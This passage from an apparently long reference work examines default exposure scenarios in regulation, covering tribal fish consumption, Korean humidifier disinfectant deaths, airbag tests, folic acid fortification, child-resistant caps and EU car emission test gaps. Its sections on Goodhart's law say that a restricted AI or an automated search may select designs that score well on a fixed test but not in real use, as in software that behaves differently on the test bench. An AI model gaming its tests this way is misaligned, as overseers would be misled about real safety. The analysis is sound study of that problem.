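The newer national surveys did little to close the gap because the tribes are so small. The four tribes together had fewer than 8,000 eligible adults, so a random national sample of 10,000 people would probably have included none of them. No percentile from such a sample would have shown how much fish they ate.

### The 175-gram default

In 2016, EPA set Washington State's fish consumption rate at 175 grams a day, the rate Oregon was already using. EPA explains in its *Washington HHC Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2016) that the rate accounts for local data, reflects what the state's tribes had told the agency, and protects people who eat fish downstream in Oregon. The rate is slightly above the 95th percentile for adults in the 1994 survey.

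Washington's government and EPA both accepted a fish rate of 175 grams, but EPA set stricter limits than the state wanted for about 144 of 200 chemicals, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Feds adopt Washington water rules to protect fish-eaters from pollution*. The limits also depend on other inputs, including, for carcinogens, the cancer risk that the regulator will accept. Raising the fish rate 27-fold while accepting ten times the risk cancels much of the added protection.

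EPA removed the Washington limits in 2020 and signed a rule restoring them in November 2022, according to its page *Federal Human Health Criteria for Washington State Waters*. The *WA HHC Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2022) shows that the agency kept the 175-gram figure. These rule changes are not evidence that tribal members changed their diets between 2016 and 2022.

In April 2024 EPA required every state to consider and protect tribes' rights outside their reservations, such as fishing rights, whenever a tribe asserts them. Twelve states sued. On 16 September 2025 EPA told the court that it would no longer defend the rule, having concluded that the Clean Water Act doesn't authorize it, according to its page *Revising the Federal Water Quality Standards Regulation to Protect Tribal Reserved Rights*. The National Tribal Water Council's *Consultation Comments on EPA's Upcoming Proposal* (2026)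 strongly opposed withdrawing the rule. By 10 August 2026 the agency was close to proposing the withdrawal, Willson (2026) reported in *EPA moves to rescind Biden-era tribal water quality rule*. Withdrawal wouldn't change the 175 grams of fish a day assumed in Oregon and Washington, which rest on separate rules, but tribes elsewhere would lose a way to make states take their diets into account.

### Why Superfund withdrew its fish and produce defaults

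Until 2014, the national defaults in EPA's Superfund program were 54 grams of locally caught fish, 42 grams of home-grown fruit and 80 grams of home-grown vegetables a day, according to the agency's table of *Recommended Default Exposure Factors* (2014). The fish default was eight times what the water program assumed in the early 1990s, but still below the tribal average.

In its 2014 update, EPA replaced all three numbers with an instruction to use site-specific values for highly exposed populations, because of the "large geographic variability" in how much of these foods people eat.

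The more typical intake varies between towns, the fewer people a national percentile covers in towns where intake is high. Suppose each town has its own median intake, and within every town the logarithm of intake has a standard deviation of 0.6. If the logarithms of the towns' medians have a standard deviation of 0.2, the national 90th percentile covers 82% of people in a town whose median is higher than that of 90% of towns. If that standard deviation is 1, it covers only 64% of people in such a town. In that second case, it covers practically everyone in a town with an unusually low median, by a margin large enough that it may force a needless cleanup. Drinking water is probably closer to the first case, because people everywhere need to drink. Fish and garden vegetables are closer to the second, because their consumption depends on rivers, soils, traditions and whether people have a yard.

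Withdrawing the default prevents assessors from copying a number that is wrong for their site. But an assessor who can't afford a survey may go back to the old default of 54 grams or leave fish out.

### When pollution has already changed the habit

A local survey can also be misleading, because people may eat less fish than they would if the river were clean. Risk assessors call this suppressed consumption.

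Suppose people along a river would eat 100 grams of its fish a day, but eat only 20 because they know it is polluted. Surveyors correctly measure 20 grams, and the regulator uses that as the default. If nearly all the exposure comes from fish, the pollution limit will be five times as high as it would be for 100 grams. The river may then stay polluted enough that people keep avoiding the fish, which keeps their exposure within the permitted amount. If they come to trust the river and return to eating 100 grams, they will take in five times the permitted amount of the pollutant.

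Harper and Walker (2015), in *Comparison of Contemporary and Heritage Fish Consumption Rates*, argue that tribes in the Columbia basin eat less fish than they historically did because of damaged habitat, lost access to fishing places, and legal and physical attacks on tribal fishing, as well as contamination. The 1994 survey recorded some of this decline. About 70% of respondents over 30 said that they or their families ate a different amount or different kinds of fish than 20 years earlier, and most of these ate less. The average net decrease was about 0.9 fish meals a week, compared with an average of 1.7 meals a week at the time of the survey. This figure is rough because respondents were recalling changes over two decades, and some described their families rather than themselves.

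Most of those who ate less gave reasons such as scarcer fish, shorter fishing seasons or smaller distributions by the tribe. The Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission put the number of adult salmon and steelhead in the river at 10 to 16 million before 1850 and about 1.2 million in 1992. The tribes caught 120,000 sockeye salmon in 1960 and 2,400 in 1990. The commission expected its members to eat more fish if the runs recovered, so a successful conservation program could make a limit based on the 1994 figures too weak.

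Surveys from 2014 and 2015, summarized in EPA's *Idaho Tribal Fish Consumption Survey* (2016), found that two Idaho tribes ate more fish than the 1994 survey had found. EPA thinks fish restoration may be one reason for the difference, but the surveys also used different methods.

Assessors can try to estimate how much fish people ate before consumption declined, known as the heritage rate. *Nez Perce Tribe Heritage Fish Consumption Rates* (2016), from an EPA-initiated study, evaluated ethnographic writing about the tribe's historical diet. Such an estimate avoids the circularity because today's pollution can't have affected a diet from before the dams and factories. But nobody knows how many people would return to that diet. Where dams have removed most of the fish, stricter pollution limits would also impose costs for years before anyone could eat that much.

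A regulator first has to decide whether to protect what people eat now or what they would eat from a clean and well-stocked river. A tribe with a treaty right to fish has a strong argument for the second. The regulator can't settle this even with a perfect survey of current habits. The choice also complicates protective accuracy, the measure that compares a default with knowledge of real behavior. Along the polluted river, a default of 20 grams matches real behavior exactly, even though people have lost most of a food they would like to eat.

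### People who eat soil

Young children swallow small amounts of soil and dust when they put their hands in their mouths. Superfund's default intake is 200 milligrams a day for a child under six and 100 for an adult. Some people eat soil deliberately. EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* suggests estimates of 1,000 milligrams a day for children who repeatedly eat unusual amounts of soil and 50,000 for people who eat earth or clay by custom, though very few studies support either number.

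A child in the first of these groups takes in five times the default amount of soil, and an adult who eats 50 grams a day takes in 500 times the default. If the soil contains 100 milligrams of a metal per kilogram, an 80-kilogram adult with the default intake gets 0.125 micrograms of the metal per kilogram of body weight a day. An adult of the same weight who eats 50 grams of soil a day gets 62.5 micrograms per kilogram.

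Daily averages can also hide a dangerous episode. Suppose a child swallows the default 200 milligrams on 29 days of the month and eats 5,000 milligrams on the remaining day. The monthly average is 360 milligrams a day, less than twice the default, but on that one day the child swallows 25 times the default. The average may be the right measure for a metal that harms people slowly, but for a poison that acts within hours, the assessor has to know how much a child might eat at once, which a long-term default doesn't show.

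### Raising the default or adding a second one

A regulator who learns of a group like those in the examples can raise the default for everyone. To cover 90% of the group in the opening example, the default has to rise from 3.6 to 10.8 units. It then covers 99% of everyone else, but permitted concentrations fall to a third of their previous level. The difficulty of meeting lower limits was part of the argument in Washington, where the state's environment director said she had tried to balance health against what businesses and local governments could comply with. Tribes wanted stricter standards than the state had proposed.

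The alternative is to keep the general default and add a higher one for the more exposed group. A court *Complaint* (2025) quotes EPA's December 2023 proposal to do this in Florida. Pollution limits would be based on eating 142 grams of fish a day where tribes have reserved rights to fish for subsistence, and 22 grams elsewhere in the state. This would spare most of Florida's polluters the cost of the stricter limits while still giving the tribes most of the protection.

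A separate default requires the regulator to know more about the group, namely who belongs to it, how much they eat and where their fish comes from. In the Columbia basin, more than half of the tribal members who fished traveled over 75 miles to do it, so stricter limits near the reservations would have missed much of their catch. Salmon also migrate, and pollution flows across borders. When people eat very different amounts of fish from the same stretch of river, the same limit has to cover all of them, so it must be low enough for the heaviest eaters. A separate default works better where someone can reduce the group's exposure separately, for example by replacing the soil in the yard of a child who eats soil.

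Raising the default for everyone also protects heavy fish eaters whom nobody has identified, so it doesn't require a map or a list of members. But the regulator still has to know how much the most exposed people take in. Fishing tribes were unusually easy to find because they had treaties, membership lists and a commission with its own scientists. A group of heavy fish eaters without any of these could remain unknown to the regulator.

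Without that knowledge, the regulator could only multiply the default by some safety factor and hope it was large enough. A factor of ten would cover 99% of the group in the opening example, but an adult who eats 50 grams of soil a day would still take in 50 times the raised default. A factor of 500 would cover that adult, but applying it to everyone's soil could push the limits for naturally occurring metals below the levels in unpolluted ground.

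## Exposures that the default scenario leaves out

A safety factor can only multiply an exposure that the scenario already includes. If an assessor assumes that nobody inhales a substance, a factor of 500 still leaves the inhaled amount at zero. The Columbia River tribes took in pollutants by eating fish, a route already in EPA's equation, so a higher fish consumption rate could account for their exposure.

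A higher exposure estimate doesn't help if the scenario leaves out a route of exposure. It also doesn't help if people can be harmed by too little of something as well as too much, because no single value guards against both. The scenario can also fail when a new product changes how people behave, since its assumptions describe what they did before. In each case, it matters what information would have revealed the problem in time. Developers could give a restricted AI a record of what people do without giving it a model of how they think.

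### Humidifier disinfectants in South Korea

Many Korean families run humidifiers in winter, when the air is dry, and microbes grow in the water tank unless someone cleans it. In 1994 a Korean company began selling a disinfectant meant to replace the cleaning, according to *Comparison of maternal and neonatal survival exposed to humidifier disinfectants*. Users poured it into the tank, and the humidifier released it into the room with the water vapor.

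PHMG and PGH, two of the main ingredients in humidifier disinfectants, were familiar disinfectants. Regulators had classed them as nontoxic when swallowed or put on the skin, but *Relationship between Exposure to Household Humidifier Disinfectants and Risk of Lung Injury* found no study of their effects when inhaled. When South Korea's environment ministry reviewed PHMG in the 1990s, the company had described it as an additive for carpets. *Exposure characteristics of familial cases of lung injury* points out that the law did not require companies to test humidifier disinfectants for inhalation toxicity before selling them.

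South Korea seems to be the only country where people left disinfectant in the humidifier water for long periods. Elsewhere, they used it to clean the humidifier and then poured it away. An assessor who assumed the cleaning scenario would have calculated a few minutes of skin contact. Doubling the amount of disinfectant or the number of cleanings would have made that estimate more cautious, but it would still have left out inhalation.

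The missing calculation isn't difficult. The strongest PHMG product that Korean health officials reported contained 6.9 milligrams per millilitre, so 10 millilitres contain 69 milligrams. Suppose that the humidifier releases all of it over an eight-hour night, or 8.6 milligrams an hour, in a bedroom of 30 cubic metres where half the air is replaced every hour. The concentration then levels off at

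8.6 mg per hour ÷ (30 m³ × 0.5 per hour) ≈ 0.58 mg/m³

The bedroom and the eight hours in this example are invented. Rats that breathed a PHMG product at 0.4 milligrams per cubic metre for ten weeks developed scarred and blocked airways. The comparison is rough because rats and people breathe differently and were exposed for different lengths of time, but it would have been alarming enough to keep the product off the market until someone had tested it properly.

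Nobody ran such a test until people had died. Doctors described fatal lung injuries of unknown cause in children in 2006 and in adults in 2011, according to *Exposures to humidifier disinfectant and various health conditions*. The Korean Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then investigated, and researchers compared patients with people who did not have the disease. In the first comparison, at a hospital, the patients had also had more contact with humidifiers, mold and insecticides, so the disinfectant was not the only possible cause. *Humidifier Disinfectants Are a Cause of Lung Injury among Adults* describes a second comparison, with people from the community, in which only the association with the disinfectants remained and the risk rose with greater exposure to PHMG. In late 2011 toxicologists exposed rats to the products, and the ones with PHMG and PGH caused damage that matched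 what doctors had seen in patients.

The government warned the public on 31 August 2011 and ordered a recall on 11 November. In OhmyNews' *대통령님, '아기를 위하여' 넣은 살균제를 기억하십니까* (2026), a father whose daughter died in 2000 blames the government for the delay and says that 198 people who kept using the products between the two dates died.

By then companies had sold about 9.5 million of the products, and researchers later estimated that 8.94 million people had been exposed and 0.95 million had suffered some harm to their health, according to *Humidifier Disinfectant Consumption and Humidifier Disinfectant-Associated Lung Injury in South Korea*. The official counts are much lower because they include only people who came forward. The journalist 최 (2026) reports in *가습기살균제 태아기 노출 33명* that 8,097 people had applied for relief by 14 September 2026 and that the government had recognized 6,080 of them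 as victims. Another 33 applicants, whose mothers had used the products during pregnancy, had not received a decision because the ministry had no research to base one on.

*20년 기다렸는데 얼마 받을지 기준도 없어* (이, 2026) reports an official death count of 1,962 as of the end of September. This count probably includes deaths that the government has not attributed to humidifier disinfectants, since officials count reported and recognized deaths separately. In Ulsan, 18 of the people reported as victims have died, and the government recognizes 13 of these deaths, according to *가습기살균제 사용했으면 꼭 신고하세요* (OhmyNews, 2026). South Korea's Supreme Court held the state liable in June 2024, and the state and the companies have shared responsibility for compensation since 8 October 2026.

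The manufacturer told parents in its advertisements to put the product in the humidifier for their baby's sake, so even the label would have been enough to foresee the exposure without a psychological model. A survey would have shown how common the habit was; in one, 18% of healthy Korean adults had used the disinfectants. But the ministry's review of PHMG as a carpet additive contained nothing about humidifiers, and an assessor with only that file could not have worked out the later use from the chemical's properties. To find it, someone had to check what companies were doing with the substance after the review.

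A rule requiring a new assessment for every new use would also have caught the missing exposure without a survey, provided that companies obeyed it. American pesticide law already had such a rule in the 1990s, when unlicensed exterminators illegally sprayed the insecticide methyl parathion inside hundreds of homes in Ohio, Mississippi and other states because it was cheap and killed cockroaches. EPA allowed it only outdoors, on crops such as cotton, where sunlight and soil microbes break it down within days. Indoors it can last for months, and officials had to move families out and strip contaminated rooms.

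An assessor could have assumed ten times as much methyl parathion residue on cotton and still learned nothing about the homes where it was sprayed. A psychologist might have guessed that people with cockroaches and little money would be tempted to use a cheap farm poison, but there was also a documented case. In 1984, doctors in Mississippi treated seven siblings after someone sprayed their house with methyl parathion, and two of the children died. The report showed that people could be exposed this way, though not how many other homes exterminators would spray.

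### Airbags and the average man

Worst-case screening relies on more of a substance being at least as harmful as less, which is true of most poisons. An assessor who checks the highest plausible exposure has then checked all the lower ones too. But if very low exposure can also cause harm, checking the highest exposure does not show whether the lowest is safe.

American airbag rules had this problem. According to *Motor vehicle safety standards*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets car safety standards, for years used only one size of dummy in its crash tests, a median-size adult man. In one of the tests that manufacturers had to pass, the dummy wore no seat belt. This looks like a cautious assumption, because only the airbag can stop an unbelted man as he flies forward, but the bag has to inflate very fast to catch him in time.

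A child who is leaning on the dashboard when the airbag inflates takes its full force at close range. So does a baby in a rear-facing seat, whose head is next to the cover, and a short driver who sits close to the wheel to reach the pedals. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the unbelted man needs a bag of strength 10 but a child close to the dashboard survives only up to 6, so no single strength protects both. If the regulator raises the test speed, the man may need a strength of 12, which puts the child in more danger.

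NHTSA estimated that by November 1996 airbags had saved 1,664 people, including 1,500 drivers and 164 passengers. Its investigators had also identified 31 crashes in which the passenger airbag killed a child. Overall, airbags had saved far more people than they had killed, but passenger airbags had killed about one child for every five people they saved.

NHTSA's *Counts for Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* lists 296 confirmed deaths from airbags up to 1 January 2009. The dead were 191 children, 92 adult drivers and 13 adult passengers, and 29 of the children were in rear-facing seats.

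In March 1997 NHTSA temporarily let manufacturers replace the unbelted barrier crash with a sled test, a change the American car makers' association had requested. The sled slows the dummy over 125 milliseconds, more gently than a rigid wall would, so a weaker bag can pass. When NHTSA proposed the change, it warned that the change might cause more deaths than it prevented, because weaker bags could fail to stop some unbelted adults. Manufacturers redesigned their airbags for 1998 and 1999. According to NHTSA's evaluation of the redesign, they removed some of the gas-generating material and made some bags smaller or set them further from the occupants.

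NHTSA's yearly figures add up to 174 deaths in crashes from 1990 to 1998, including 52 in 1997 and 48 in 1998. That leaves 122 for the following ten years, or about 12 a year, although far more cars had airbags by then. The redesign doesn't account for the whole decline, because safety campaigns were also urging parents to put children in the back seat. But *An Overview of Frontal Air Bag Performance* (2008), a summary of findings by an expert panel, credits the redesigned bags with reducing deaths. Researchers who compared death rates in cars with older and newer bags found no general loss of protection for adults, so the trade-off was smaller than NHTSA had feared it might be.

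NHTSA solved the problem permanently with a later rule that requires manufacturers to test with dummies of a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old as well as the median man, so the regulator no longer has to decide which of them is the worst case. Manufacturers can meet the occupants' opposite needs with an airbag that adjusts its force or switches off when a child is in the seat.

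Data on where people sit and how big they are would have revealed the danger, and observers can record both without asking what anyone is thinking. Engineers had warned since the 1970s that an airbag could injure a child close to the dashboard. Manufacturers also voluntarily tested dummies of other sizes, as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, noted in a letter about the certification test. What they knew about smaller people did not affect whether a car passed.

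Crash data took longer to show the problem. Kindelberger of NHTSA reports that the agency first confirmed a child's death from an airbag in 1993, but that its national sample of crashes contained no airbag deaths until 1997. A sample can easily miss such rare events. If 30 of these deaths occur in a year and the sample includes one in a hundred fatal crashes, the chance that it contains none of them is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. NHTSA learned of the deaths by investigating individual crashes in which an airbag seemed to have caused harm, and it greatly expanded these investigations in 1996.

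### Fortified flour

Governments that add nutrients to food also have to protect both people who get too little and people who get too much. Since 1998, American millers have had to add 140 micrograms of folic acid to every 100 grams of enriched flour and other grain products. Getting enough of this vitamin early in pregnancy reduces the risk of serious brain and spine defects in the baby. Too much can hide the anemia that would alert a doctor to vitamin B12 deficiency, which is most common in older people, so health authorities advise adults to stay below 1,000 micrograms a day.

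Suppose that everyone should get at least 100 micrograms a day from flour. Someone who eats 50 grams of it would need a level of 200 micrograms per 100 grams. At that level, someone who eats 600 grams would get 1,200 micrograms, which is too much, and to keep this person within the limit the level can't exceed 167. In general, a safe level exists only if

highest intake of flour ÷ lowest intake of flour ≤ upper limit of the nutrient ÷ amount needed

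In the example, the left side is 12 and the right side is 10, so no level protects both people. (The example's numbers are invented, except for the legal level and the upper limit.) At the legal level of 140, the light eater gets 70 micrograms and the heavy eater gets 840. American health authorities still advise women who could become pregnant to take a supplement, which makes up the shortfall without changing anyone else's intake.

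An assessor who treated folic acid like a pollutant would assume a high intake of flour to be safe, and so set a low fortification level. This would protect heavy eaters but leave light eaters with too little folic acid, and a more cautious default would make the shortfall worse. To choose a sensible level, the government needs to know how much flour the lightest and heaviest eaters consume, whether the light eaters include many women of childbearing age, and who already takes supplements. An ordinary diet survey can answer all of this. The assessor needs the lower percentiles of intake, which tables of upper-bound defaults leave out, but doesn't need to know why people eat the amounts they do.

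### Child-resistant caps

A survey describes how people behaved before the new product existed. If the product changes their behavior, even an accurate survey can lead the designer to the wrong answer.

In 1972 the American government began requiring bottle caps that children would find hard to open, first on aspirin and some other drugs. Viscusi, the economist who later recalculated Superfund risks, thought parents would change their behavior in response. Some might leave the caps off because they were a nuisance, and others might be less careful about where they kept a bottle that was supposedly childproof. A designer who estimated the benefit by assuming that children would reach the bottles as often as before, and that most of them would fail to open the cap, would have left out both possibilities.

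Viscusi (1984) reported in *The Lulling Effect* that child-resistant caps had no significant effect on the rate of aspirin poisonings, while the number of children swallowing painkillers had risen alarmingly since 1972. He attributed this to parents becoming less cautious with medicines in general, including those without the new caps. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi (1985) looked at product safety rules more broadly and found no clear evidence that they had made products safer.

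How large would such a response have to be? Suppose children used to get hold of an aspirin bottle 100 times and opened it every time. With the new caps, suppose that parents leave 20% of bottles open and that a child can open 15% of the rest. The share of bottles that a child can get into is then

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.32

Parents would have to let children reach the bottles more than three times as often to cancel the benefit. A smaller increase is enough if carelessness spreads to unprotected medicines. If children also used to open 100 bottles of those, total poisonings for the same number of encounters fall from 200 to 132 (32 + 100). An increase of just over half in how often children reach medicines then cancels the benefit. Viscusi's argument about spillover is therefore the more worrying part of his case, and a study of aspirin bottles alone would miss this effect.

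The evidence on deaths points the other way. In *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which took over responsibility for the caps, estimated that they had saved about 700 children from fatal poisoning by aspirin and prescription medicines since the early 1970s. Its staff allowed for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much of the medicines people used. Changes in use matter because people were also buying far more of other painkillers, such as acetaminophen, in those years. Children would have found more of these at home even if their parents had been as careful as ever, which weakens Viscusi's explanation for the rise in analgesic poisonings.

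CPSC was evaluating a rule it enforced, but its estimate is better evidence of whether the caps saved lives, since Viscusi looked at poisonings rather than deaths. Both results can be right, because fewer children might die if those who got past the cap swallowed less. CPSC still counted 55 deaths of children under five from medicines and household chemicals in 1989 (*National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, 1993).

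Another change to aspirin at about the same time makes the effect of the caps harder to isolate. Manufacturers limited bottles of children's aspirin to 36 tablets of 81 milligrams each, or 2.9 grams in total. A 12-kilogram child who empties the bottle takes in about 240 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which can make the child ill but is below the roughly 500 at which toxicologists start to worry that a dose could be fatal. Unlike the cap, this limit prevents a fatal dose even if the parents leave the bottle open, unless the child finds a second bottle or adult tablets.

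Records made before 1972 could not have shown how people would use child-resistant caps, because nobody had yet used them at home. Regulators could test the caps, though. Under the American standard, panels of young children try to open each type of package, and adults try to open and close it. The current standard uses adults between 50 and 70 years old, because older people tend to leave off caps they can't manage. These tests measure behavior directly but under supervision, so they can show whether older adults are able to close a cap, but not whether they do so at home.

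Researchers could have found that out by giving the caps to a few hundred families and visiting them months later. Surveys of poison center callers now collect such information after the event. Worst Pills, Best Pills describes one in which 4,496 callers answered questions about how young children had got hold of pills, and 72% of the cases involved children aged two or younger.

Researchers can run either the trial or the survey without a model of what parents are thinking, but they have to decide what to check when they visit. A team that had not considered that parents might become less careful with medicines in general would probably have checked the aspirin bottles and ignored the unprotected ones beside them.

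## What happens when a design is optimized against a fixed scenario

Child-resistant caps may have changed how parents behaved. But a default exposure scenario can stop protecting people even if their behavior stays the same, because designers adapt their products to that scenario.

Suppose a laboratory tests pipe coatings in cold water, and the assessor assumes that everyone drinks cold water. Some households fill their kettles from the hot tap, where the water picks up more of the additive, but the default exposure is set high enough to cover them. An engineer who submits a single coating will probably get a sound verdict. But if the engineer uses software to generate a thousand coatings and picks the one that releases the least additive in the cold-water test, the verdict is less reliable. Some coatings score well because they release little at any temperature, and others because they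 hold the additive in cold water but release it in hot water. The winner probably scores well for both reasons, so households that use hot tap water are less safe than its score suggests.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide once people use it as a target. The law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart's writing on monetary policy in the 1970s. A restricted AI would have this problem as easily as any other designer, even without intending to, because choosing the design with the lowest score requires no knowledge of people.

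An error in the assumed number of litres affects every coating equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can be wrong if the error is in an assumption that affects some coatings more than others, such as the water temperature.

### The best of a thousand designs

The following example is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. Each possible design has two exposures: the one calculated in the default scenario, and the one its heaviest real users would get. The example assumes that

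- the logarithms of the two exposures are jointly normal across designs, with a correlation of 0.5;
- one standard deviation equals a factor of 3 for both, so about two thirds of designs lie between a third of the typical exposure and three times it;
- the designer draws designs at random and keeps the one with the lowest scenario exposure, knowing nothing about the real one.

Let m be the number of standard deviations by which the best of the designs can be expected to beat the typical one. It is 1.54 for 10 designs and 3.24 for 1,000. With a correlation of ρ, the typical results are

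scenario exposure falls by a factor of 3^m

real exposure falls by a factor of 3^(ρm)

| Designs compared | Scenario exposure falls | Real exposure falls | Overstatement of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 1,000 | 35-fold | 5.9-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 209-fold | 14-fold | 14-fold |

(The last two columns agree only because the correlation is exactly one half.)

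The search helps the heaviest users, who typically take in about a sixth as much with the best of 1,000 designs as they would have otherwise. But it shrinks the margin, which is the ratio of the scenario exposure to these users' real exposure. Suppose the default was cautious enough that the margin was 3 for a typical design. It falls to 1.3 after a search of 10 designs, to 1 after about 27, and to 0.5 after 1,000, when these users take in twice what the calculation shows.

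This may not matter if the winner's calculated exposure is far below the safe level. But a designer may use the apparent safety margin to improve something else. For example, they might put 35 times as much additive in the coating to make the pipe last longer. The calculated exposure would return to its level before the search and still look acceptable, but real exposure would be 5.9 times as high as before the search.

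With a correlation of −0.2, real exposure rises even without this step, and choosing the best of 1,000 designs roughly doubles it. Such a correlation could arise if some coatings seal the additive in during the laboratory test and release it afterwards, since a better seal leaves more to come out later. An assessor who compared a handful of designs would hardly notice the correlation, because it accounts for only 4% of the variation in real exposure.

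A regulator could try to compensate with a safety factor. For the best of 1,000 designs, the factor would have to be 1.4 if the correlation is 0.9 and 72 if it is −0.2, but the regulator can't learn the correlation without finding out what real users take in. The example also assumes that designers draw designs at random, when they usually improve a design step by step. The bell curve may not hold for the extreme designs that a long search turns up, so the row for a million is the least trustworthy.

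### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

For most chemical products, nobody has measured both the result in the fixed scenario and the result in actual use, but researchers have tracked both for cars in Europe for over twenty years. Cars are only an analogy, since the carbon dioxide from an exhaust pipe isn't an exposure in the sense used so far, but their official test is also a fixed scenario, in which a car runs through a prescribed sequence of speeds in a laboratory. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) explains that regulators compare the average test result of each manufacturer's new cars with a target, and the manufacturer pays a penalty if the average is over the target. The comparison doesn't include on-road emissions.

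The longest series comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than in the test. By 2016 the gap was about 37%. Auto Express' *Real world and official fuel economy gap grows* reports an older ICCT series, covering eight countries, that rises from 9% to 42%. Both series rise by about 33 percentage points under the same test.

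The EU began replacing the test in 2017 with a more realistic one, the WLTP. Peter Mock of the ICCT warned then that the new procedure also had loopholes and that the gap between official and real emissions could grow again, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). For cars registered in 2018, the new test cut the gap from 33% to 8%. Over the next four years, the ICCT found, official emissions fell by 7.3% and real emissions by 2.3%, so less than a third of the official improvement appeared in real driving. ICCT (2024) put the gap for 2022 at 14.1%.

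The renewed growth is less certain than the first rise. Most of these figures come from German drivers who log their fuel on a website. When Díaz and colleagues reprocessed the data, they found a gap of 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023. Fuel meters inside the cars show a larger gap, but it grew by only one percentage point, from 18% to 19%, over the same period.

### The plug-in hybrid assumption

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery or on an engine, so its emissions depend on how often the owner charges it. The official figure includes an assumption about this, called the utility factor, which is the share of the distance that people are expected to drive on electricity:

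official emissions = utility factor × emissions on battery + (1 − utility factor) × emissions on engine

The laboratory measures the two emission values. The utility factor is a default about a habit, much like the 2 litres of water.

New cars in the EU have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and the *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) presents the first results. About 124,000 plug-in hybrids averaged 139.4 grams of emissions per kilometre in real use, 3.5 times their official figure of 39.6. They emitted only 23% less than ordinary petrol and diesel cars. The European Commission concluded that people charge these cars much less than the test assumes.

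The emission figures allow a rough estimate of the share of distance driven on electricity. If a plug-in hybrid running on its engine emits as much as the average petrol or diesel car in the same data, the official value implies an electric share of 73%, and the real value implies 23%. Plug-in hybrids are heavier, so both shares are probably somewhat higher. The sample was small and came mostly from a few manufacturers, but larger samples have since shown wider gaps between official and real emissions. Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 265% for cars registered in 2021 and 401% for those registered in 2023. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* uses EU data on 220,000 cars to calculate emissions for 2024 of 24 grams in the test and 145 on the road. In a single year, official emissions fell by 15% while real emissions rose by 5%.

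Official emissions can fall without any change in charging because the utility factor rises with the car's electric range. A simplified version of the curve is

utility factor = 1 − e^(−25 × electric range ÷ reference distance)

The reference distance is a constant that regulators choose, and a larger one lowers the factor. It was originally 800 kilometres. European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) amended the test rules to raise it in two steps, planned for 2025 and 2027. ICCT (2022) lists the new values as 2,200 and 4,260 kilometres. With the simplified curve, and counting emissions on battery as zero, the change looks like this:

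| Reference distance | Assumed electric share, 60 km range | Assumed electric share, 100 km range | Fall in official emissions from the longer range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 km | 85% | 96% | 71% |
| 2,200 km | 49% | 68% | 37% |
| 4,260 km | 30% | 44% | 21% |

Under the original assumption, a manufacturer could cut a car's official emissions by 71% with a bigger battery, even if the owner never plugged the car in. The reform brings the assumed share closer to real habits and makes it less profitable to design for the assumption. Transport & Environment (2025) still expected real emissions to be 18% above the official ones after the second step.

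The first step took effect in 2025, but the second is now in doubt. In March 2026, European car makers and suppliers asked the Commission's president to freeze the factor in a letter, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*. The Commission has since proposed postponing the second step until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. From 2030, the factor would be regularly updated to match on-road data.

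The Commission wants to encourage longer electric ranges. Under the simplified curve, a car with a range of 80 kilometres would keep an assumed electric share of 60% instead of dropping to 37%, so its official emissions would be about a third lower than under the planned rule. Its real emissions would still depend on how often the owner charges it.

### Optimization, cheating and bad assumptions

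A gap between a car's test results and its performance on the road doesn't by itself show that the manufacturer optimized the car for the test. The test may have been unrealistic from the start. The Commission had expected a gap of about 16% under the new test, because a laboratory can't reproduce everything that affects a car on the road. Much of the gap for plug-in hybrids also arose because regulators guessed wrong about how often people charge their cars, and that guess would have been wrong for any design.

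If manufacturers optimize cars for a fixed test, the gap between official and real-world emissions should grow over time. The rise from 4% to 37% fits this well, but other factors can also widen the gap. The Commission found that the difference in grams was 1.5 to 2.5 times as large for heavy cars as for light ones, so the average gap grows when people buy more SUVs. The percentage gap also grows as official values fall. Seven grams that no test captures are 4% of an official value of 170 grams and 6% of 120 grams, but this effect is far too small to explain a gap of 37%.

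Nearly all of the recent growth in the ratio of real to official emissions for plug-in hybrids comes from the fall in official emissions. If real emissions had stayed at the 139 grams of the first report while official emissions fell to 24, the ratio would have risen from 3.5 to 5.8, close to the sixfold gap for 2024. This pattern is consistent with manufacturers designing for the utility factor, but they may equally have fitted bigger batteries because customers asked for them, which would produce the same result.

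Optimizing a car for a test is different from cheating on the test. An engineer who tunes an engine for the speeds in the test has built a car that really does emit less at those speeds. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognized the official test and fully switched on the controls for nitrogen oxides only then, so the controls were never fully on when customers drove the cars. Transport & Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion* accused manufacturers of planning something between the two. While a new test was replacing the old one, manufacturers would test cars under both. They could aim for low results in the old test, which counted towards the 2020 and 2021 targets, and high results in the new test, which would set the starting point for later reductions.

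The law needs this distinction because it punishes intent, but the distinction is less useful for predicting what a search will produce. A program that tries thousands of versions of engine software and keeps the one with the best test result could arrive at a version that behaves differently on the test bench than on the road, even though nobody asked for that. The engineers might not find out unless they drove the car.

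### Hidden, varied and multiple scenarios

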